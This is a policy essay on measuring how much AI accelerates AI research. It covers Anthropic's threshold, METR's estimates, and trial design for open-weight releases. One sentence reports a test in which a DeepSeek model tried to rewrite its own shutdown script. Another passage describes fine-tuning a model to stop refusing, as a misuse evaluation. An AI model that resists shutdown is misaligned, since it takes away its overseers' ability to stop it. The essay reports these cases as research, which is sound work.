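None of these policies requires a randomized trial. A company could test OpenAI's High level fairly directly by randomly giving some teams the model and others an additional engineer. A trial would provide only part of the evidence for the acceleration thresholds, because computing power and the difficulty of finding new ideas also affect the pace of progress. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations will show whether a model has passed a threshold.

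### What happens at Anthropic's threshold

Crossing Anthropic's threshold does not automatically stop a release. The company plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by employees or other AI systems. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically, and it aims for its own testers to become better at defeating its safeguards than all its bug bounty participants combined. At least one outside reviewer would examine its reports on this work. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that at this threshold Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, and that the policy describes those goals as public targets instead of hard commitments.

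In its policy, Anthropic recommends stricter standards for the industry as a whole. A developer should make a strong argument that its model will not make even users backed by powerful states much more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use it through the developer's products or steal its weights. The developer should make similar arguments about malicious employees and the AI systems themselves. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting these standards alone, because a company that paused might fall behind less careful competitors. But it promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

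### Tests and surveys, February to August 2026

Tests of a model's abilities can be good evidence that it is below a threshold. A model that repeatedly fails at tasks that automated research would require probably can't automate research. Once a model passes the tests, they can't show how much further its abilities go. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force, but said that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective.

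Its February risk report also relied on a small staff survey. If 19 randomly chosen employees all said that a model could not replace a researcher, that result would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with about 15% of the staff thinking that it could.

METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research in May and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic had framed them, and METR's own experience with unreliable self-reports. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. An AI that can't replace any researcher might still make all of them much faster. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report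 depended heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published, including its research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Some readers used METR's 2025 trial to discount the surveys. *wunan's shortform* shared a criticism of an earlier Anthropic system card (a document describing a model's abilities and risks). In that card, the heaviest users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. The discussion cited the trial as a reason to disbelieve these figures, but one trial with older tools can't show how much to correct them.

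In its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that acceleration was well short of a doubling. Taken literally, the fourfold gain that staff reported in a poll would produce slightly more than a doubling under Greenblatt's rough rule. Anthropic's conclusion could therefore hold only if staff had overestimated their gain or if the gain mattered less for overall progress than the rule implies. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* reads the figure as researcher uplift in the "serial" sense and considers a gain that large very unlikely. The poll therefore could not settle whether Anthropic was near its threshold.

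### The August estimate

By August, Anthropic was less confident. Benzinga (2026) reported that, according to the company's August risk report, AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The most concrete task-based tests had begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer captured improvements in the models.

The unpublished version was more worrying. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version gave a central estimate just below 2, which it described as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

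In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low. METR also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

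A company can also learn of a doubling too late. Suppose it finishes a model every two months, scores typically scatter around the trend by two months' normal progress, and the pace then doubles. After three new models, the new slope is only 1.4 standard errors above the old one. The gap reaches 2.2 standard errors with the fourth model, six months after the first. The research that produced the first of these models happened even earlier. According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors in a November 2 filing that it had in the past recognized a significant acceleration only after it had occurred.

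System cards published in the fall gave higher figures than the April statement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites estimates of at least 1.5 times from the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from the card for a model in Haiku, a line of smaller Claude models.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment, published on November 5, used far more internal evidence than its earlier reviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on October 29, with a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access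 to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index created by Epoch AI. Such an index puts models on one scale even if they took different benchmarks. In Epoch's version, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The method finds the values that best fit all the known scores. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%.

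METR compared the index's rate of increase after October 2025 with its rate from March 2024 until then. If the index had previously risen by one point a month, an acceleration of 1.9 would mean 1.9 points a month, or nearly two years of earlier progress in one year. Making every point larger or smaller by the same factor would not change this ratio. But if a point near the top of the scale represents a smaller real improvement than one lower down, the index could show an acceleration that did not happen.

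| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

According to Bot Mutiny, the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration would be measurement error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison with those developers' models misleading. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which analyzed Mythos Preview's unusually high scores, had raised the opposite possibility, that Anthropic tunes more heavily for its internal benchmarks.

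Mowshowitz argues that someone who saw only the public models could believe that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased internal models don't fit that account. This matters for Anthropic's threshold because a single jump would not by itself suggest that acceleration will continue.

The index mainly covers tasks with clear right answers, and METR limits its conclusion to such tasks. Models could improve twice as fast at them without doing so at choosing research questions or managing a long project. However, METR did not find obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

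Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and report whether they depended on redacted material. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement, but it would have let outsiders judge METR's reasoning.

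### Attributing the acceleration to AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the current pace is 1.9 times the earlier one, 80% of the additional 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier one. METR thinks that other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025 and that AI became more important later.

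Unlike a trial, the assessment had no control group, because METR could not observe how Anthropic would have done over the same year if its staff had worked without Claude. METR therefore had to consider what else changed and whether those changes were large enough to explain the result. The benchmark trend shows how much faster the models improved, but evidence about the cause had to come from other sources, such as the interviews and internal data.

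Another possible explanation for the acceleration was faster growth in training compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview might have used more compute than the trend would predict, because leaked information described it as part of a new tier of larger models. If so, progress might slow once compute returned to trend. METR saw the company's data on training compute and, according to Lorica, was confident that faster compute growth did not explain the acceleration.

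New methods are harder to rule out as a cause of faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models showed a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. People could have invented such a method without help from AI, and the benchmarks would still have shown an acceleration.

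Researchers and AI may also both contribute to a gain in a way that no percentage describes well. Suppose researchers find a better training method, and AI agents then run hundreds of experiments to improve it. Neither would have produced the full gain alone, so any way of dividing it between them is partly arbitrary. A trial avoids this difficulty because it estimates only how much worse the results would have been without AI.

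A company could get better evidence about part of the cause by randomly choosing which projects can use its newest model. This would measure how much the model speeds up those projects, but not how much their results speed up the whole company, because other teams would use those results too. EconoTimes noted in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) that METR had cited no decisive evidence for the cause, and METR calls its 80% estimate substantially uncertain.

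### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

The day after METR's assessment appeared, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She relied on METR's conclusions that capabilities were improving about twice as fast and that AI was probably the main reason this pace continued.

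The policy's wording on causes supports her reading, because it requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, not all of it. METR's guess of 80% meets that condition even if it is somewhat too high.

Whether the pace has doubled is much less certain. Treating METR's interval for the main estimate as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. That figure leaves out uncertainty about how to analyze the benchmarks, which could lower the estimated ratio to 1.4 or less.

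Anthropic's policy and METR also use different baselines. The policy refers to the fastest sustained progress without significant help from AI, while METR used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If the pace varied during that period, the fastest stretch would be harder to double than the average, and METR's ratio would be too high by the policy's standard. But AI had probably begun to help before October 2025, so the average may include some acceleration, which would make the ratio too low. The published evidence doesn't show which error is larger.

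Cotra checked whether the claim was plausible by estimating how much faster researchers would have to work. Doubling the pace of overall progress without more computing power requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and she used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments and labor matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Good ideas also become harder to find as research advances, which raises her rough estimate to 10 times.

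This figure is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic staff had informally reported, but both numbers are uncertain and may agree by chance. Cotra's calculation also requires a much larger uplift for a doubling than Greenblatt's rule, which requires only about 3.5. If computing power and algorithms each supply half of normal progress, an uplift of 3.5 would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of √3.5, or about 1.87, and overall progress by a factor of only about 1.4.

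Zinner compared three versions of Anthropic's filing for investors. In the original, from October 26, Anthropic stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In the November 2 version, it added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the November 10 version, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

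In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling the company expects as well as one it observes, and the system card concerned a single model.

Cotra and Anthropic agree that the company has met its threshold, but Cotra thought the doubling had probably occurred, while Anthropic based its decision on what it expected to happen. Acting on a forecast is sensible if benchmark results arrive months after the research behind them, but it makes the decision harder to check. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and the redactions to METR's assessment covered forecasts for future models.

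The practical consequences are also unclear. The policy requires full outside review when a risk report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold through its expected pace but no current model has crossed it, this review may not be required yet. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications and would publish further reports.

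Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy shortly before its planned public offering. The Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, criticized the company for racing toward AI that can build itself. On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as its latest.

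### Google DeepMind's steadier trend

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

This is compatible with METR's finding about Anthropic, because the companies may use AI differently and their indexes may combine different benchmarks. But it is a reason not to infer acceleration from the share of code that AI writes, which was large at both companies.

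Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored above the company's trend. The company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment. That explanation could be right, but outsiders have little way to check it, or Anthropic's, without a comparison between similar projects with and without AI.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. The pace may have changed after October, or the help he described may have been valuable but too small to change the trend. More frequent releases are also weak evidence of faster progress, since a company can spread the same improvement across more models.

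## What a trial must show to inform the release of model weights

The thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly concern what a model does for the company that built it. Publishing a model's weights helps people outside the company, and, as OpenAI has acknowledged, the company can then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. A trial could inform the decision to release weights if it used the right comparison and participants, tested the model as outsiders would use it, and finished before the decision was made. No published productivity trial has met all these conditions.

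### The best model people can already download

To take invented numbers, suppose a research group works 1.8 times as fast with the best model it can download as with no AI, and 2.5 times as fast with the best model it can rent over the internet. A developer is considering publishing a new model that would make the group 2.1 times as fast as with no AI. The new model's benefit depends on the comparison. The group would work more than twice as fast as with no AI, but only about 17% faster than with the best model it can already download, and slower than with the best model it can rent.

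| New model compared with | Uplift |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 2.1 |
| Best downloadable model | 2.1/1.8 = 1.17 |
| Best rented model | 2.1/2.5 = 0.84 |

A developer that held back any model with an uplift of at least 2 over no AI would hold this one back. But the group would then keep using the model that already makes it 1.8 times as fast, so the release would add only 17% to its speed. This marginal uplift is the effect the developer controls. A group that already rents the stronger model would gain no speed, though it might still want a copy that no provider can monitor or switch off.

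OpenAI used a comparison of this kind for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI gave more weight than in earlier releases to how much the model added to existing technology, because the company could do so little after releasing it.

The models available for comparison can change during testing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, but Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out before testing ended. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, had found a specially trained version of gpt-oss generally better than R1 on biology tasks. OpenAI's follow-up tests found the two newer models competitive with that version. A long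 trial would have the same problem and would tend to overstate what a release adds.

Marginal uplift also has a serious weakness as a release criterion. If each new open model makes researchers 1.15 times as fast as the one before, five releases double their speed (1.15⁵ = 2.01), although no single developer has added much. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend also considering absolute risk. The American security think tank CNAS (2026) similarly argues that Chinese models should be judged by what they can do and not only by how far they trail the leaders. A developer could guard against the problem by setting separate limits on uplift over today's best downloadable model and over the best one from a fixed date.

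### Who would use the weights

Most of the evidence on how much models help with AI research comes from the staff of AI companies, who have a lot of computing power and practice. Outside groups usually have less of both, and it isn't obvious whether they would gain more or less from the same model.

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that outsiders can't turn today's open models into self-improving AI, because the models are too weak and research takes enormous amounts of computing power. The author works at a company that serves open-weight models, and discloses this. Greenblatt's rough rule gives some support to the point about computing power. Suppose an open model makes a lab's researchers 1.5 times as productive, but running it takes up 20% of the lab's chips. The lab's progress then speeds up by a factor of 1.5^0.55 × 0.8^0.45, or 1.13. If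 the model took up half the chips, the factor would be 0.91, and the lab would be better off without it.

This argument is weaker for a large company or government that has plenty of chips but no strong model of its own. Published weights would give it a finished model to build on, which could save it much of the work of training one. A trial that times people using the model as an assistant would not measure that benefit.

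The two sides of this debate also measure the gap between open and closed models differently. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes open models as catching up with the most capable proprietary ones. danielms, who compares open models with those that leading companies keep for internal use, thinks the gap is probably widening. Both could be right. The comparison with internal models is more relevant to whether a release would speed up frontier AI research, and the comparison with public ones to what an outside group would gain.

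A group's skill could raise or lower how much it gains from a model. Some of the Copilot trials suggested that less experienced programmers gained more, but beginners may use a model badly. A useful trial would therefore recruit several kinds of outside group and report their results separately. The groups of greatest concern would be the hardest to recruit, since a rival developer has little reason to reveal how much a competitor's model helps it.

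### The model after others have changed it

Once a model's weights are published, outsiders can train away its refusals, train it further on their own field, connect it to better tools, and run it without the filters that a hosted service puts around it. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by Concordia AI, a safety organization, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. The test didn't measure the model's usefulness, but it shows how much a downloaded model's behavior can differ from the hosted version's.

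A trial run before release can include some of these changes. The developer could fine-tune the model for AI research, give it the best available agent software, and let participants use that version. The trial can't include tools that nobody has built yet. If better software raises a model's uplift from 1.2 at release to 1.5 a year later, even a perfect trial on release day would have measured 1.2.

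Performance with a hosted model can also improve after a trial, but the provider can run another trial and tighten access. A developer that publishes weights has to allow for later improvement before release, and there is little evidence on how much to allow.

### Why the timing is difficult

Biology offers a precedent for using randomized evidence in decisions about safeguards. In a 2025 trial by the research organization Active Site, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, using either the internet alone or the internet and several language models. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* explains that the organizers removed the biosecurity safeguards from some of the models, so the trial came closer to testing what a determined user could get from them. Experts also forecast the results. A smaller pilot, *Measuring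 skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared people using ChatGPT and the internet with people using the internet alone. A trial for a weight release could copy most of this design, but its comparison group should have the best downloadable model as well as the internet.

Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, wrote for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while it was underway. A team of four spent more than a year preparing and running the trial. AI companies usually have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on every model.

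The proposal would work for hosted models, because a company can strengthen their safeguards if the next trial finds a problem. Righetti points out that it doesn't apply to releases that nobody can roll back. In those cases, the trial has to be done before the release.

METR's second productivity trial suggests how long this might take. It began in August 2025, and METR listed about 300 tasks from around 40 developers in its progress report for September to November. Trials in other fields can take longer. The Center for Global Development notes that a randomized trial sometimes takes two years or more from planning to final data, by which time the AI model it tested may no longer be available.

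### How many tasks a trial needs

The main estimate from Becker and colleagues, based on 246 tasks, had a standard error of about 0.079 in the logarithm of time. A standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. For an 80% chance of telling two speed factors apart at the usual significance level, the difference between their logarithms has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance test plus 0.84 for the power). The number of tasks is therefore:

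n = 246 × (2.8 × 0.079 / Δ)²

Δ is the difference between the logarithms of the two factors being compared. A trial needs about 25 tasks to distinguish a factor of 2 from no effect (Δ = ln 2 ≈ 0.693), and about 1,100 to distinguish a factor of 2 from 1.8 (Δ = ln(2/1.8) ≈ 0.105).

| Speed factors to tell apart | Tasks needed |
| --- | --- |
| 2 and 1 (no effect) | 25 |
| 2 and 1.5 | 145 |
| 1.2 and 1 (no effect) | 360 |
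| 2 and 1.8 | 1,100 |
| 2 and 1.9 | 4,600 |

These figures assume that each person works under both conditions and that task times vary as much as they did in 2025. A trial that gives each person only one model would need more data.

They also treat the tasks as independent, which is wrong if AI helps some people much more than others. Suppose the effect on log time has a standard deviation of 0.3 across developers, which is a guess. With 16 developers, this variation alone gives a standard error of 0.3/√16, or 0.075, when the result is meant to apply to similar people elsewhere. Telling 2 from 1.8 requires a standard error of about 0.038, so no number of tasks from 16 people would be enough. At 15 tasks each, the trial would need roughly 135 developers and 2,000 tasks.

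A company could afford a trial with 2,000 tasks. At the first trial's rate of $150 an hour and two hours per task, pay would come to about $600,000. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

More data would do little to reduce the other uncertainties. Suppose a trial with 1,100 independent tasks measures a speed factor of 1.8 for coding, with an interval from 1.67 to 1.94. If researchers had spent half their time on code, Kwa's simple formula gives a researcher uplift of 1.34, with an interval from 1.29 to 1.39. But if the share of time spent on code could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, the uplift could range from 1.19 to 1.51. That range is about three times as wide, and adding more tasks wouldn't narrow it.

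The trial could also miss the people who gain most from AI, as METR suspects its second trial did, or the tasks that participants withhold. Its participants might have far more or far less computing power than a typical outside group. Sample size is therefore often a smaller obstacle than validity, especially when the trial is testing whether a model has a large effect. A 150-task trial with the right comparison and participants would be more useful than a 2,000-task trial that lacked them.

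### Ability tests in place of a trial: gpt-oss

OpenAI was fairly careful in releasing gpt-oss, though it did not run an uplift trial. To find out how dangerous someone intent on misuse could make the model, it tried to produce the most dangerous version itself.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary who had strong technical skills and perhaps several million dollars to spend on computing, but could not train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Then they trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges. They call this process malicious fine-tuning.

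The biology version scored below OpenAI's o3, a hosted model, on all but one of the company's internal biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High level for biology. The hacking version also did worse than o3, and neither it nor any other model could complete a simulated network attack without hints. In biology, gpt-oss looked at most slightly more capable than other open models. Wallace and colleagues hadn't fine-tuned those other models, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added.

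OpenAI defines its High level in biology by uplift. A model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they would otherwise have. OpenAI judged whether the model met this definition from its answers to questions, without involving any novices. That was reasonable evidence in this case, because a model that often misses the error in a laboratory protocol is unlikely to help a novice who has made that error.

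OpenAI gathered less evidence on AI self-improvement. It did no malicious fine-tuning in this area because it judged that the model was far from High capability and that a little extra training was unlikely to change this. It ran three benchmarks, in which the model had to fix software problems, reproduce code changes made by OpenAI staff, and replicate published AI research. On the staff code changes, the gpt-oss models scored only two percentage points below o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model. Overall, o3 and o4-mini performed best.

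The conclusion was probably right. Outside researchers could already pay for o3 and o4-mini, so a somewhat weaker model was unlikely to speed up their work much, even if they could modify it freely. A trial probably would not have changed the decision. But this reasoning depends on stronger models already being available, so it would not apply to a developer that wanted to release the weights of the best model in the world.

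METR (2025) reviewed the fine-tuning method before the release and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. By METR's account, OpenAI carried out five of the urgent ones and part of the sixth, on clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to the thresholds or whether the company changed them.

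The review was also narrow. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could implement within 14 business days, which would have ruled out even a small new trial. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It also did not consider better-funded users, such as a company that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result, although such a group might well gain the most in AI research.

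### Open-weight releases in 2026

No developer appears to have published a trial of AI research uplift alongside an open-weight release in 2026. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none.

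Thinking Machines, an American AI company, did more than most developers to assess the risks of releasing its Inkling models' weights. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the company's internal tests, a worst-case fine-tuning study and early access for four outside organizations. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The outside testers covered general misuse, vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and loss of control, but not research acceleration.

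It is also missing from the risk policy that DeepSeek published on December 3. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which overlaps with research acceleration but is not a measure of it. Still, its structure would suit a research threshold. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek tests every model it plans to publish without the safeguards of its hosted service, and sorts it into one of three levels in each area:

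| Level | Compared with existing models | Condition for publishing weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, strict mitigation and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and a documented safety margin |

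DeepSeek records the safety margin internally, so outsiders may never see it. The policy's status is also uncertain, because 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported that the document had disappeared from the company's website by December 4.

### Two rules for uncertain evidence

A developer with an imperfect trial still has to decide whether to release the weights. It could follow a permissive rule and withhold them only if the whole confidence interval for uplift lies above the threshold, or a cautious rule and release them only if the whole interval lies below it.

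Suppose a new open model's marginal uplift had the same interval as the returning developers in METR's second trial, 0.92 to 1.61, and the threshold was 1.5. The permissive rule would allow publication because the lower bound is below 1.5, but the cautious rule would forbid it because the upper bound is above 1.5. If the trial had been four times as large with the same estimate, the interval would have been about 1.06 to 1.40, and both rules would have allowed publication.

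The rules therefore differ most when the evidence is poor. Under the permissive rule, a developer that wants to publish does best with a small trial or none, since a wide interval almost never lies entirely above the threshold. Under the cautious rule, the same developer has a reason to pay for a precise trial.

The best argument for the permissive rule is that withholding weights gives up real benefits, while releasing them may do little harm. Thinking Machines argues that without strong open models, expertise in training and deploying AI could become concentrated in a few companies, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern it. Outside safety researchers also need models they can inspect. If a rival is about to publish something similar, withholding gives up these benefits and prevents very little harm. danielms comes close to this position on today's open models, but for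 an unusual reason. danielms calls for stopping frontier development and considers a ban on open weights a distraction from that goal. Thinking Machines prefers a middle course, choosing at each step the most open option that the evidence supports.

The main argument for caution is that a developer can publish withheld weights later but can't withdraw published ones. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that openness should depend on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. The known errors in uplift trials strengthen the case for caution because they would mostly make uplift look too small. The trials miss heavy AI users, tasks that participants withhold and tools that don't exist yet, so the true uplift is more likely to be above the reported interval than the statistics suggest.

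A simple calculation shows how the costs compare. Let B be the benefit of publishing, L the loss if the model turns out to be dangerous, p the probability that it is, and D the cost of waiting for a trial. Publishing now is worth B − pL on average. If the trial always detects a dangerous model, waiting is worth (1 − p)B − D, because the developer publishes only the safe ones. Waiting is better if:

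p(L − B) > D

If the benefit of release is 100, the loss from delay is 10 and the loss from releasing a dangerous model is 1,000, waiting for a trial is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds about 1.1%. If releasing a dangerous model would lose only 150, the chance has to exceed 20%. Both thresholds double if the trial detects only half of the dangerous models. An unreliable trial therefore weakens the case for waiting for its results, but not the case for withholding a model that already looks dangerous.

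Nobody knows L for research acceleration, and the calculation should also include the benefits of faster research. But it suggests that the same rule shouldn't apply to every model. If a model is clearly weaker than those people can already download, L is close to zero and a long trial would be a waste. L could be enormous for a frontier model, so skipping the trial would be justified only if a few months' delay would do great harm. DeepSeek's levels roughly follow this logic, with a nearly permissive rule at L1 and a cautious one at L3.

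### Running the trial before publishing the weights

Staged access reduces the downside of the cautious rule. The developer first offers the model through its own servers, where it can monitor use and cut off users, and decides later whether to release the weights. Thinking Machines lists monitored access, hosted fine-tuning and vetting of defenders among the possible stages. DeepSeek's policy already requires one approval to host a model and another to publish its weights.

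During the hosted stage, the developer could recruit outside research groups and randomly assign each of their tasks to the new model or to the best downloadable one. As in METR's comparison of two Claude models, nobody would have to work without AI. Both models would have the same computing budget and equally good tools. The threshold and the planned analysis would be public before any results came in.

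Such a trial need not be very large. By the earlier formula, distinguishing a marginal uplift of 1.2 from no effect takes about 360 tasks, before allowing for differences between people. At two hours a task, forty participants could do nine each within eight weeks, or about 18 hours of work per person. If the result were worrying, the developer could keep the model hosted or restrict it further, and nobody outside would have a copy of the weights.

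Hosted access can't reproduce everything that people could do with the weights. A fine-tuning service may allow only certain kinds of training, and people who know that the developer is watching may avoid some uses. The developer could partly make up for this by fine-tuning the model for AI research and giving that version to vetted participants. This would combine OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss with a measurement of what people can do with the fine-tuned model. It would also give more people access to a more capable model, which is a risk even when the weights stay private.

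The hosted stage has to be long enough to run a trial, but competition pushes developers to shorten it. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and uploaded the full weights on July 27, a day ahead of schedule. Eleven days is too short to run a trial, though it might be enough to recruit participants.
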